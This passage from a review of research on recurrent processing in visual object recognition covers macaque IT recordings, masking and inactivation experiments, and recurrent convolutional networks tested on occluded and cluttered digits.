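IT sites began to respond to both groups of images at practically the same time, with a median difference of 0.17 milliseconds, and 151 sites in V4 also showed no significant difference. This suggests that the lag did not arise because challenge images took longer to reach IT. A weak response doesn't explain the lag either, because the IT sites fired 17 percent more for challenge images at around 150 milliseconds.

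Contrast did not predict solution time. When Kar and colleagues also equalized brightness, contrast and the mix of coarse and fine detail across 118 images from each group and repeated the recordings, a lag of about 24 milliseconds remained. In the original images, the lag stayed near 30 milliseconds at both low and high levels of clutter, blur and object size. The lag was about 33 milliseconds for the photographs alone, so the computer-generated pictures did not cause it.

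The lag also does not depend on the task. It was about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys only watched the images in quick succession. Older recordings from two monkeys that had never learned the task showed a lag of 34 milliseconds, compared with 30 in the trained animals under a matched analysis. Whatever causes the lag seems to start automatically when the image appears.

These controls don't show where the extra processing happens. Kar and colleagues note that 30 milliseconds is enough for at least two more processing stages. The signal could loop between IT and lower visual areas, return from prefrontal or perirhinal cortex, pass through structures below the cortex, or circulate within IT through lateral recurrence.

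### Late activity and network models

If late IT activity depends on recurrence, a feedforward network should predict it poorly. Kar and colleagues used linear regression to predict each site's responses from AlexNet's activity, fitting the regression on half of the images and testing it on the rest. Between 90 and 110 milliseconds, AlexNet accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variance, or the variation across images that is not noise. This dropped below 20 percent later, when solutions to many challenge images emerged. The recordings were still reliable then, and the drop was larger for challenge images than for control images.

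Between 150 and 250 milliseconds, four feedforward networks with more than 20 layers explained 5.8 percentage points more of the variance than three with eight layers. The deeper networks also got fewer images wrong, and the images they still missed had even later solution times in IT.

The recurrent network in the comparison was CORnet, which has four layers named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. It has recurrent connections within each layer and processes an image over five time steps. CORnet predicted late IT responses better than the eight-layer networks did. Its earlier steps best fit early IT activity and its later steps best fit late activity, as one would expect if both systems transform the image repeatedly.

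Extra layers and lateral loops both improved the late fit, so the comparison does not show that the loops themselves are essential. Kar and colleagues suggest that very deep networks partly approximate the brain's recurrent processing in unrolled form. But networks have not kept becoming more like IT as they have grown deeper and more accurate. Linsley, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues argue in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that more accurate networks now tend to fit IT less well.

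### Cutting the processing time short

Kar and colleagues then used backward masking to test whether the monkeys needed the late activity. A scrambled image replaced the test image after one of five exposure times and stayed on the screen for half a second. Early masks hurt recognition of challenge images more than recognition of control images. The monkeys scored 0.5 lower on challenge images after 34 milliseconds of exposure, 0.81 lower after 67 and 0.33 lower after 100. At the next exposure, which the paper gives as both 134 and 167 milliseconds, the difference was 0.40. It disappeared at 267 milliseconds.

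This links the timing in IT to behavior, which recordings alone cannot do. But as in the occlusion experiments, interpreting the result as a loss of recurrence assumes that the mask does not disrupt the first feedforward wave.

### What challenge images have in common

Challenge images are defined by a network's failure, so a different network would produce a different set. Kar and colleagues found that two networks similar to AlexNet struggled with the same images, but the deeper networks solved many of them.

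The gap between the monkeys' score and AlexNet's also predicted solution time better than any measured visible property of the images, or all of those properties combined. Its rank correlation with solution time was 0.44. For each property, the researchers compared solution times for 32 images at the high end with 32 at the low end. Occlusion, object size and distance from the center of gaze were significant but very weak predictors. The researchers do not list clutter as a significant predictor.

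Kar and colleagues conclude that labels such as "occlusion" or "clutter" are an inefficient way to find images that need recurrence. The groups of 32 were small, and the occluded images may have been easier than the heavily occluded ones in other experiments. Still, a network that gets better at recognizing occluded objects may not have acquired what monkeys use to recognize challenge images.

The challenge images are not adversarial examples either. Kar and colleagues made them without using any network's gradients and did not optimize them to fool AlexNet, the monkeys or any other system. The experiment therefore can't show whether late processing in IT would correct an optimized perturbation or amplify it.

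### Other explanations for late activity

*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* points out that a feedforward system could also take longer on hard images, because activity builds up gradually at each stage. This buildup needs some internal memory, which is a minimal form of recurrence, but it doesn't need lateral or top-down loops that revise the first interpretation. Equal response onsets don't rule out this explanation, because a response can start on time and still build slowly.

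Kar and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Classifiers trained on IT activity at 110 to 120 milliseconds lost more than half of their accuracy when tested on activity after 140 milliseconds. If the same pattern had only grown stronger, the early classifiers should have continued to work. A gradual build-up may still contribute, and recurrent circuits are one way to produce it, as *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) notes when discussing the extra time people need to recognize objects in odd orientations.

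Late changes could also reflect fatigue in individual neurons. Dinh, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT*, tested this by directly activating neurons in a small region of IT with light. A model in which each neuron adapts to its own activity reproduced the responses to weak stimulation but failed as stimulation grew stronger. They conclude that interactions between neurons also shape the response, though the experiment did not compare easy and hard images.

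A more specific proposal is that some late activity signals prediction errors. In predictive coding, a higher area predicts the activity of a lower one, and some neurons respond to the mismatch between the prediction and the input. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo, 2018) looked for such signals in face-selective regions at the back, middle and front of IT in two monkeys.

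They moved the parts of a monkey's face around inside its outline and kept 21 arrangements that initially drove neurons at the back of IT more than 90 percent as strongly as the intact face. Eight of these were consistent with a face seen from the front, and the other 13, such as one with a single eye in the middle, were not.

The competing explanations predict different changes over time in the responses of neurons at the back of IT. Simple adaptation should leave the neurons' preferences roughly unchanged, and so should normalization, which scales responses by the activity of neighboring neurons. If the neurons accumulate evidence or receive feedback that supports the best interpretation, they should increasingly favor normal faces. If they signal errors, they should favor normal faces less and less, because a normal face becomes predictable once the front of IT has detected it.

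At the back of IT, 66 percent of the 115 sites preferred normal face arrangements between 60 and 90 milliseconds, but only 34 percent did between 100 and 130. Sites at the front continued to prefer normal faces. Issa and colleagues reproduced this pattern with models that compute prediction errors between stages, but not with feedforward models with added adaptation, normalization or lateral inhibition.

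This suggests another explanation for the extra firing that Kar and colleagues recorded around 150 milliseconds. Objects in odd poses on unrelated backgrounds may be hard to predict, so some of that firing could be error signals. These might help the monkey recognize the current image, or they might only adjust connections for the future. But signals used only for learning would not explain why object identity becomes readable later. Issa and colleagues also tested only faces.

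### Recurrent processing of clear images

Recurrence also seems to shape responses to easily recognized images. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face-selective cells while macaques viewed more than a thousand clear, isolated faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each cell's tuning as a direction in a space of image features, where the cell fires more for images farther along that direction.

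At first, a cell's tuning direction was similar for faces and objects and pointed toward faces, which helps detect them. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the tuning changed within 20 milliseconds. In one of the two regions studied, 62 percent of cells reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions. With enough cells, the later activity identified individual faces better than the early activity. Other objects did not cause this switch in these cells.

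Late activity may therefore add finer information about an object that the brain has already detected, as well as help with hard images. Shi and colleagues favor local recurrence as the cause of the switch because it happened later in the region farther forward, so feedback from there is unlikely to have triggered it. A recurrent model with simple lateral inhibition also reversed its tuning. Issa and colleagues' models with lateral inhibition failed, but they were meant to explain a different change in tuning. Doris Tsao, a co-author of the 2026 study, says in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the team still lacks decisive evidence for local circuits over top-down input.

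There is also evidence of longer loops in people. In *Recurrent connectivity supports higher-level visual and semantic object representations in the brain*, von Seth, Nicholls and colleagues (2023) used MEG while 36 people named 302 familiar objects in clear pictures. They tested whether earlier activity patterns in one region helped explain later patterns in another. Influence from the front of the temporal lobe toward its rear was related to high-level visual features at roughly 250 to 400 milliseconds, and to the objects' meaning at around 400.

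People who named the objects more slowly showed stronger feedback related to meaning. This correlation does not show whether the feedback helped them or resulted from their difficulty. The feedback also came well after the solution times in monkey IT, so it is probably not the process behind the 30-millisecond lag. Von Seth and colleagues included no degraded images, so they could not test whether feedback increases when recognition is harder. Their result does show that finding recurrent exchange during recognition of a hard image doesn't establish that the difficulty caused it.

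### Newer recordings and model comparisons

The method for measuring solution time gives each classifier only one 10-millisecond window, so it misses any information that may lie in how activity changes from one window to the next. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4 and IT in two macaques viewing 1,000 images from 100 categories. A linear classifier using the best single window identified the category 23.5 percent of the time. A small recurrent network that received the whole sequence from 50 to 240 milliseconds reached 42.5 percent, but only 30 percent when trained with the windows in shuffled order.

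Neurons that receive signals from IT might therefore identify an object before its measured solution time. The lag might still remain, since both groups of images could become readable sooner. Anthes and colleagues also found two phases of communication from V4 to IT within the period that researchers usually treat as a single feedforward wave. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped predict IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at 80 milliseconds helped predict IT activity at 120 milliseconds. The second phase carried more abstract information. Some of what looks like extra processing inside IT could therefore reflect a second signal from V4, although loops might have shaped that signal too.

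Later work also qualifies the finding that the lag persists during passive viewing. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded IT responses to 1,320 images both during passive viewing and during an object discrimination task. The 38 current networks they tested predicted IT activity less well during the task, and the drop was much larger at 170 to 200 milliseconds than at 70 to 100. So although the late solutions appear without a task, doing the task seems to change late activity in ways the networks don't predict.

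CORnet's advantage may not extend to moving images. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) showed two monkeys 300-millisecond videos and recorded from 131 IT sites. Recurrent networks predicted the responses about as well as feedforward ones. Networks trained on video did modestly better, but only for late responses, at about 480 to 570 milliseconds. These responses came much later than those in the 2019 study, and the input was changing, so the result narrows the earlier finding but doesn't contradict it. For still images, Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, that recurrent networks match late activity better. But they warn that the gain in realism may be marginal unless models also reproduce the brain's timing and connections between areas.

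New recordings confirm the difference between early-solved and late-solved images and suggest that it has a source outside IT. *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout* (Wehrheim and Kar, 2026) reports recordings from 437 IT neurons and 234 ventrolateral prefrontal neurons in two macaques performing object recognition on 1,320 images. Prefrontal activity explained about 10 percent of the variance in IT responses, and markedly more for late-solved images. Removing the part of the IT signal that prefrontal activity could predict made classifiers less accurate at identifying objects, especially in late-solved images.

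This favors top-down feedback as part of the explanation, though the signal was removed from the data rather than from the brain. Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, had already taken the more direct approach of inactivating the prefrontal region while recording from IT.

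## Experiments that interrupt recurrent processing

Recordings show that IT cortex takes longer to represent some objects, but not whether the observer needs the late activity to recognize those objects. To test this, researchers interrupt visual processing and measure how much recognition worsens. They can show a second image right after the first, send a magnetic pulse through the skull, or silence a piece of cortex by cooling it or injecting a drug.

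The results bear on three claims that the literature often runs together:

- Recognizing hard images takes extra time after the first wave of activity.
- It requires recurrence of some kind, whether lateral or top-down.
- It requires lateral connections in particular.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it. Needing extra time does not show that the brain relies on recurrence, since a slow feedforward system would also need it, and even a brain that relied on recurrence could get all of that recurrence from top-down feedback rather than lateral connections.

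### How a mask could interrupt recurrence

Suppose a picture of a car appears for 30 milliseconds and then a noise pattern replaces it. In a macaque, the car's signal reaches V1 after about 66 milliseconds and IT after about 100. The noise reaches V1 at about 96 milliseconds, so V1 is already responding to it when feedback about the car arrives from IT. *The Limits of Feedforward Vision* (Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly, 2012) describes Lamme and Roelfsema's proposal that the noise impairs perception through this mismatch between levels. The noise signal follows the car's signal up the hierarchy, so the car's initial feedforward signal should reach IT intact.

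The same conflict could arise within a single area, where neurons still responding to the car would exchange signals with neighbors that have begun responding to the noise. So even if this account is right, masking can't distinguish top-down feedback from lateral recurrence.

Several recordings fit the account. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse found that masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1, which distinguish a figure from its background. Imaging studies in people, which Wyatte and colleagues also cite, found that masking weakens the coupling between low-level and high-level visual areas. In their 2014 review, Wyatte and colleagues describe an MEG experiment by Boehler and colleagues. When people recognized a target despite the mask, their V1 signal changed between 100 and 120 milliseconds. This change came about 27 milliseconds after V1 first responded and 11 milliseconds after higher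 visual areas did, consistent with a signal returning from those areas to V1.

*Beyond core object recognition*, by Rajaei and colleagues, offers further support. After about 140 milliseconds, a classifier trained on the brain's response to an unoccluded object at one moment also worked at other moments if no mask was shown. With a mask, this generalization disappeared, as expected if the mask removes sustained activity but spares the first wave. But the difference between masked and unmasked trials was statistically significant only for occluded objects, so this is weak evidence about how a mask affects the brain's response to a clear image.

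### Objections to masking

A mask may also cut the feedforward signal short. IT neurons keep firing after their first spikes, and Rolls and colleagues found that masking greatly reduces the information these neurons carry. Because neurons are noisy, a later stage that adds up their spikes gets a better estimate from a long response than from a short one. If a mask shortens the response, it would therefore reduce accuracy even in a brain without recurrent connections.

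This could also explain why masks do more damage to hard images. Suppose a feedforward observer chooses between two objects, and its sensitivity $d'$ grows with the square root of the time $T$ for which it collects evidence, as it does when independent noise averages out:

$$d' = k\sqrt{T},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the signal strength and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppose $k$ is 0.3 for a clear image and 0.1 for a degraded one, and a mask reduces $T$ from 225 to 100 milliseconds. Accuracy drops from 99.9 to 98.3 percent on the clear image and from 86 to 76 percent on the degraded one. The mask lowers accuracy about six times as much on the degraded image, even though this hypothetical observer has no recurrence.

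Wyatte and colleagues argue that extra time shouldn't help a purely feedforward model, because it receives no new information. That is true of a model whose units settle immediately and have no noise, but it doesn't necessarily hold for real neurons.

Wyatte and colleagues also argue against an older feedforward theory, in which the signal from the mask travels through a faster channel, catches up with the signal from the picture and inhibits it. There is little neural evidence for such inhibition between channels. The theory was also meant for masks that sit beside the target, whereas most object recognition experiments use masks that cover it. However, they acknowledge that they did not design their experiment to rule this theory out.

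A mask can also add noise, because the response to it mixes with what remains of the response to the picture. If the mask contains pieces of objects, those pieces may lead the viewer to choose a wrong category. These objections don't undermine the claim that hard images take extra time, but they weaken the inference that the extra time is due to recurrence.

### Masking occluded and low-contrast objects

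Wyatte and colleagues tested whether masks impair recognition more when an object is degraded. Volunteers sorted grayscale pictures into six categories: cannons, cars, fish, guns, keys and trumpets. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds. On half of the trials, a mask made of scrambled patches from the object pictures then appeared for another 100 milliseconds.

The experimenters occluded the objects in the pictures by placing soft-edged gray patches over them at random, 29 for light occlusion and 73 for heavy occlusion. In some pictures, they also reduced the object's contrast to 25 percent of the original. The main analysis covered 16 people and compared three conditions: light occlusion at full contrast, heavy occlusion at full contrast, and light occlusion at low contrast. It excluded pictures with both heavy occlusion and low contrast because accuracy on them was too close to guessing.

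Masking reduced accuracy in every condition, but more for the degraded pictures than in the control condition. This extra drop was modest for heavy occlusion ($p=0.03$) and much clearer for low contrast ($p<0.001$). The drop in the control condition was also significant, so accuracy there was not already at its maximum.

The result supports the claim that degraded images take extra time to recognize. It doesn't show that the extra time is used for pattern completion, because the clearest effect came from low contrast, which removes no part of the object. Low contrast weakens the feedforward signal, so the evidence-gathering explanation is especially plausible here. The masks also contained fragments of objects from the same six categories, so some errors may have come from competition.

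Wyatte and colleagues simulated the experiment to show how recurrence could produce the effect. Their network has top-down connections between neighboring layers, which supply 10 to 20 percent of a layer's input. When an object is heavily occluded, the lower layers respond weakly at first, then the IT layer settles toward a stored pattern and its feedback strengthens their responses. A mask that arrives during this recovery stops it. When the object is clear, the IT layer settles before the mask arrives.

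The simulation reproduced the larger effect of masking on both kinds of degraded pictures. But the researchers timed the mask at 25 processing cycles to fit the human data, so the match in timing is not independent evidence. When they removed the top-down connections, activity leveled off early and the occluded patterns stayed incomplete. This shows that the model needs feedback, but the researchers did not compare it with a feedforward model that gathers noisy evidence.

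### Pictures in rapid succession

In a rapid stream of pictures, each picture masks the one before it and interrupts its processing. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2018) used such streams during MEG. Seventeen people saw sequences of 11 pictures, at either 17 or 34 milliseconds per picture, and reported whether a face had appeared. The sixth picture, the target, was one of 12 faces or 12 objects. For comparison, people also saw each of the 24 targets alone for 500 milliseconds.

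Participants could do the task even at the fastest rate, with a $d'$ of 1.95, compared with 3.58 at 34 milliseconds per picture. The researchers then trained classifiers on the MEG signal at every millisecond to measure how well it distinguished individual pictures. They also measured how much better the signal separated a face from an object than two members of the same category, which shows when category information is clearest.

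| Time per picture | Peak for individual pictures | Peak for category |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 121 ms | 136 ms |
| 34 ms | 100 ms | 169 ms |
| 17 ms | 96 ms | 197 ms |

Faster presentation made the first peak earlier and the second later. The peaks were 15 milliseconds apart at 500 milliseconds per picture, and 101 milliseconds apart at 17 milliseconds per picture. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues infer that the stream of pictures cuts off the first wave of processing, and that recurrent processing then takes longer to extract the category. A fixed feedforward cascade should produce category information at about the same time at all three speeds. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues also traced some of the recurrent signals to early visual cortex by comparing the MEG signal with fMRI, which fits feedback from higher areas.

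The two peaks move in opposite directions, which is better evidence for recurrence than a drop in accuracy. But if the peak for individual pictures comes earlier because the next picture cuts the response off, then masking at these speeds disrupts the first wave of activity, which masks are usually assumed to leave intact. The readout of individual pictures was also weaker at faster rates, and slow accumulation from this weaker signal could delay category information without recurrence. Leftover activity from the five pictures before each target may also have interfered.

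People can do some recognition tasks under even stronger interruption. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* cites experiments in which observers detected a target in a stream of images shown for only 13 milliseconds each. Wyatte and colleagues suggest that detecting one kind of target may need little more than the feedforward response, while choosing among several similar categories takes longer. They also suggest that fast recurrence may already contribute to detection.

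### Magnetic pulses and cooling

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids the problems of adding a second image. A coil held against the head disrupts the cortex beneath it with a brief magnetic pulse, at a moment the experimenter chooses. According to the 2014 review by Wyatte and colleagues, Koivisto and colleagues applied pulses over V1 and V2 while people judged whether pictures contained an animal, and found that pulses between 90 and 210 milliseconds after the picture appeared impaired performance. Camprodon and colleagues applied pulses over V1 and found two vulnerable periods, at about 100 and 220 milliseconds.

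By 100 milliseconds the first signals have passed V1 and reached IT, so V1 seems to do something necessary after sending them on. It could be receiving feedback, or it could be passing on delayed feedforward signals, since low-contrast parts of a picture take longer to drive V1. Wyatte and colleagues reply that these faint parts carry little information when the picture is clear. This is a weaker reply for a degraded picture, which may consist mostly of faint parts. A pulse over V1 would also disrupt the lateral connections there, not just incoming feedback.

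Cooling can isolate feedback better, because an experimenter can silence a higher area and record from the lower areas it feeds back to. Hupé and colleagues cooled V5, a motion area, in monkeys and recorded from V1, V2 and V3. Neurons responded much less to moving bars while V5 was silent, and the drop was largest for low-contrast bars. So top-down signals can amplify weak input, though V5 is outside the ventral stream and the experiment did not test recognition.

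### Silencing prefrontal cortex

Kar and DiCarlo tested whether late IT activity during object recognition depends on the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Their images included early-solved ones (with short object solution times) and late-solved ones (with long object solution times). They used an injected drug to silence parts of this prefrontal region and recorded from IT while monkeys performed object discrimination tasks. This let them measure the effect on the neural representation and on the monkeys' choices at the same time.

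Silencing the region degraded the information IT carried about the objects from about 150 milliseconds after the image appeared. The monkeys also made more errors, mainly on late-solved images, and the size of this deficit was consistent with the loss in IT. Both the IT activity and the monkeys' pattern of choices became more like those of feedforward models.

Silencing prefrontal cortex changed the activity recorded in IT, which means that signals return to IT from prefrontal cortex, directly or through other areas. If prefrontal cortex only used the finished representation to choose an answer, silencing it should have made the choices less accurate but left IT unchanged. A general loss of alertness is an unlikely explanation, since it should also have affected early activity and images solved early.

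This experiment is the most direct support for the claim that primates need recurrence to recognize some hard images. It identifies a long-range, top-down loop. The loop may overlap with attention, because attention signals from the frontal lobe start to reach visual areas at about the same time. The drug acts for much longer than a single trial, so the experiment can't show exactly when the prefrontal signal has to arrive.

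Long inactivation can also understate what an area contributes. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports that using light to silence groups of motion-sensitive neurons changed monkeys' decisions, but the effect faded over tens of minutes, apparently because the rest of the brain adjusted to the loss. If the same happens when prefrontal cortex is silenced, a small deficit wouldn't mean that the region normally contributes little.

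### Evidence about lateral connections

Silencing neurons in a visual area removes their feedforward signals as well as their lateral ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of lateral connections. In *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT* (2019), Rajalingham and DiCarlo silenced small patches of IT in monkeys. Silencing each patch produced a different pattern of recognition errors, predictable from which objects the neurons there distinguished. In *Chemogenetic suppression of macaque V4 neurons produces retinotopically specific deficits* (2021), Kar, Schrimpf and colleagues suppressed V4 neurons with a drug that acts on artificially introduced receptors. This impaired both IT activity and object recognition, specifically in the affected part of the visual field. V4 is a main source of input to IT, so a purely feedforward system would show the same deficits.

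*Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation* describes using light to activate inhibitory neurons, which then silence their neighbors. In three monkeys, light on V1 profoundly impaired vision at the matching locations and nowhere else. An experimenter could test whether late IT activity is necessary by using such a method to silence IT after the first wave of activity has passed through. But this would block signals from V4 and prefrontal cortex as well as those circulating within IT. A test of lateral recurrence would have to weaken the connections between IT neurons while preserving their other inputs and their output.

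Hupé, James and colleagues (2001), whom Wyatte and colleagues cite, found that a static texture surrounding a V1 neuron's patch of the scene changes the neuron's response even without feedback from V2. Lateral connections within V1 are a plausible explanation, though other areas could also send the signal. The finding concerns texture and doesn't show whether recognition depends on this effect.

Other experiments, such as Dinh and colleagues' on neural fatigue, stimulate IT to study its internal interactions. In an earlier experiment, Dinh, Karami and colleagues (2025, *Visual stimuli amplifies the effect of optogenetic stimulation in the inferotemporal cortex*) reported that looking at an image increases the effect of such stimulation. Monkeys also have the most trouble detecting the stimulation when the screen is blank.

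*How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* considers two explanations for this. Recurrent activity within IT might suppress the added signal when the area is quiet, or the neurons might respond to the light but produce too little activity for later areas to detect. Only the first involves recurrence within IT, and even if it is correct, it concerns detecting an artificial signal rather than recognizing a degraded object.

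In a model, researchers can remove one kind of recurrent connection and keep the other. O’Reilly and colleagues set all top-down connections in their object recognition network to zero but kept the competition within each layer, which allows only the most active units to stay on. They found that this competition also makes the network more robust to occlusion. The competition is a form of lateral inhibition, implemented as a simple rule instead of individual connections. It suppresses wrong interpretations but does not fill in missing edges.

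## Recurrent convolutional networks trained on cluttered, occluded and noisy images

Lateral connections are much easier to isolate in an artificial network than in a monkey's visual cortex. An engineer can build one network with lateral connections, another with top-down connections and a third with neither. Training all three on the same degraded images and comparing their accuracy shows which kinds of degradation lateral recurrence can help with.

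### The recurrent layer

Liang and Hu introduced the basic design in 2015, when they added lateral connections to the layers of an ordinary convolutional network. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended it with top-down connections. In the extended design, layer $m$ computes its activity at time step $t$ as

$$h_m^{t}=\sigma\big(W_m^{B}*h_{m-1}^{t}+W_m^{L}*h_m^{t-1}+W_m^{T}*h_{m+1}^{t-1}+b_m\big).$$

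- $h_m^{t}$ is the activity of layer $m$ at step $t$, a stack of feature maps. $h_0^{t}$ is the image.
- $W_m^{B}$, $W_m^{L}$ and $W_m^{T}$ are the filters for bottom-up (feedforward), lateral and top-down input.
- The star stands for convolution.
- $b_m$ is the bias, a learned constant for each feature map.
- $\sigma$ sets negative sums to zero.

The bottom-up term uses activity from the current step, while the lateral and top-down terms use activity from the previous one. On the first step there is no earlier activity, so both recurrent terms are zero and the network behaves like a feedforward one. It produces an initial output after this step, which later steps can revise. Liang and Hu's layer is the same without the top-down term.

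Spoerer and colleagues ran their networks for four steps. At each step, a readout takes the largest value in every feature map of the last hidden layer and converts these values into one score between 0 and 1 for each category. To train the network, they unrolled it and added up the errors from all the steps:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{t}\ell(\hat y^{t},y)$$

Here $\hat y^{t}$ is the set of scores at step $t$, $y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between them. A further term discourages large weights. Because the early steps count too, training favors networks that reach the right answer as soon as possible. The researchers measured accuracy from the last step's scores, which were generally the best.

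### A gap in a contour

Three units in a row are enough to show how lateral connections can fill a gap. Suppose each unit detects a short horizontal edge, and a contour runs through all three positions, but something covers the middle one. The bottom-up input is then $x=(1,0,1)$. Each unit also receives 0.4 times the previous activity of its immediate neighbors, so the layer equation becomes

$$h^{t}=\max\big(0,\;x+Wh^{t-1}\big),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4&0\\0.4&0&0.4\\0&0.4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

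| Lateral updates | Outer units | Middle unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.06 |
| Many | 1.47 | 1.18 |

The first lateral update raises the middle unit from 0 to $0.4\times(1+1)=0.8$. The middle unit then excites its neighbors, which excite it in return. The activity settles when $o=1+0.4m$ and $m=0.8o$, where $o$ is the activity of each outer unit and $m$ is that of the middle unit, so $o=1/0.68\approx1.47$ and $m\approx1.18$. With a lateral weight above about 0.71, the activity would grow without limit.

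Suppose there is no contour, but a small disturbance produces the false input $(e,0,e)$. The same weights turn it into $(1.47e,\,1.18e,\,1.47e)$. Because the rule treats a partly hidden contour and a pattern that resembles one in the same way, it enlarges the false edges by the same factor as real ones and adds a third false edge in the middle.

This small layer also shows why random noise and an attack can have different effects. Suppose all three units are active, so that small changes don't push any of them below zero. A disturbance in the proportions $(1,\,1.41,\,1)$ grows to 2.3 times its size, measured as the square root of its summed squares, while one in the proportions $(1,\,-1.41,\,1)$ shrinks to 0.64 times its size. Random noise mixes all such patterns and grows by a factor of about 1.5. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the pattern that grows most. Real networks have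 many more feature maps and could learn weights that suppress some of these patterns, but a network that can complete contours hasn't necessarily learned such weights.

Lateral connections can also make units compete. If the weight in the example is changed to $-0.4$, the hidden contour $(1,0,1)$ stays as it is, with the gap unfilled. An input of $(1,\,0.3,\,1)$ settles at $(1,0,1)$, because the two strong units suppress the weak one between them. This helps if the weak signal came from a fragment of another object, but does harm if it came from a faint part of the contour. LCANets, a family of networks, rely on competition in their first layer, and O'Reilly and colleagues used it in part of their model. A trained network can combine excitation and inhibition, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it fills in the target or suppresses whatever covers it.

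### Digits under debris and clutter

Spoerer and colleagues compared four networks with different connections: B (bottom-up only), BL (bottom-up and lateral), BT (bottom-up and top-down) and BLT (all three). Each had two hidden layers. Recurrent connections add parameters (learned weights and biases), so the researchers also trained two larger feedforward networks. B-F had twice as many feature maps as B, and B-K had 5 by 5 filters instead of 3 by 3.

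The debris and clutter tasks used computer-generated digits of the same font and size, so that almost all the difficulty came from the degradation. In the debris task, 10, 30 or 50 fragments of digits covered a single target digit. In the clutter task, three, four or five whole digits overlapped, and the network had to name all of them. A third task used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The researchers trained each design separately on each version of a task, using 100,000 images for debris and clutter, and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The table gives the percentage of errors, along with parameter counts from *Corrigendum* (Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte, 2018).

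| | B | B-F | B-K | BT | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,898 | 38,218 | 26,794 | 19,114 | 28,330 | 37,546 |
| Debris, 10 fragments | 6.24 | 4.23 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Debris, 30 fragments | 40.73 | 31.16 | 11.68 | 7.31 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Debris, 50 fragments | 75.63 | 68.49 | 29.58 | 17.01 | 11.13 | 9.32 |
| Clutter, 3 digits | 9.35 | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.97 | 2.45 | 1.85 |
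| Clutter, 5 digits | 19.57 | 16.50 | 13.97 | 15.80 | 12.31 | 11.50 |
| Strong noise | 39.04 | 35.15 | 17.44 | 8.69 | 11.51 | 8.85 |

Lateral recurrence helped most against debris. With 50 fragments, BL's error rate was 11 percent and B-K's was 30 percent, although the two have nearly the same number of parameters. B-K had learned the digits but had trouble with the debris. After training on heavy debris, its error rate on clean digits was only 0.34 percent, lower than BL's 2.11 percent.

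The advantage was much smaller for clutter. Recurrent networks with lateral connections still made the fewest errors, but adding digits reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced that of the feedforward networks. B-K also made fewer errors than BT with four and five digits. Spoerer and colleagues first analyzed these results as if the digits within one image were independent. They repeated the analysis with a suitable test for the *Corrigendum*, and no conclusion about significance changed.

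The researchers suggest that B-K did well for a feedforward network because its larger filters give each unit input from more of the image, as lateral connections do over several steps. Some of the benefit of recurrence may therefore come from this wider input rather than from repeated revision. The statistical tests measure variation between images, not between training runs, because the researchers relied on each design reaching similar accuracy every time they trained it.

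Liang and Hu had already found that a network with lateral connections could compete with larger feedforward networks on unoccluded images. The recurrent networks of Spoerer and colleagues also did better on clean MNIST digits, with an error rate of 0.95 percent compared with 1.43 percent for B-K. So recurrence in these networks helps with clean images as well as degraded ones, even if degradation makes its effect larger.

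### Digits and household objects behind occluders

Identical digits covered by scattered fragments are very different from natural occlusion. Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019), in *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders*, arranged digits at different simulated distances, with two to four of them in front of the target. They trained the same six designs on either one view of the scene or two, as two eyes would see it. With four occluders and one view, BL had an error rate of 46 percent, compared with 51 percent for B and 52 percent for B-F. With three occluders and two views, the gap between BL and B was wider, with error rates of 20 and 27 percent. The second view apparently gave recurrent networks more information they could use.

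Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019) repeated the comparison in *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects*, using handwritten digits and computer-rendered images of 79 household objects. Two other objects hid 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of each target. Recurrence helped less here. Across all occlusion levels with one view, the error rates were 21.2 percent for B, 20.0 for B-F, 19.6 for BT, 18.9 for BL and 18.2 for BLT. At 80 percent occlusion, every design failed on at least half of the images.

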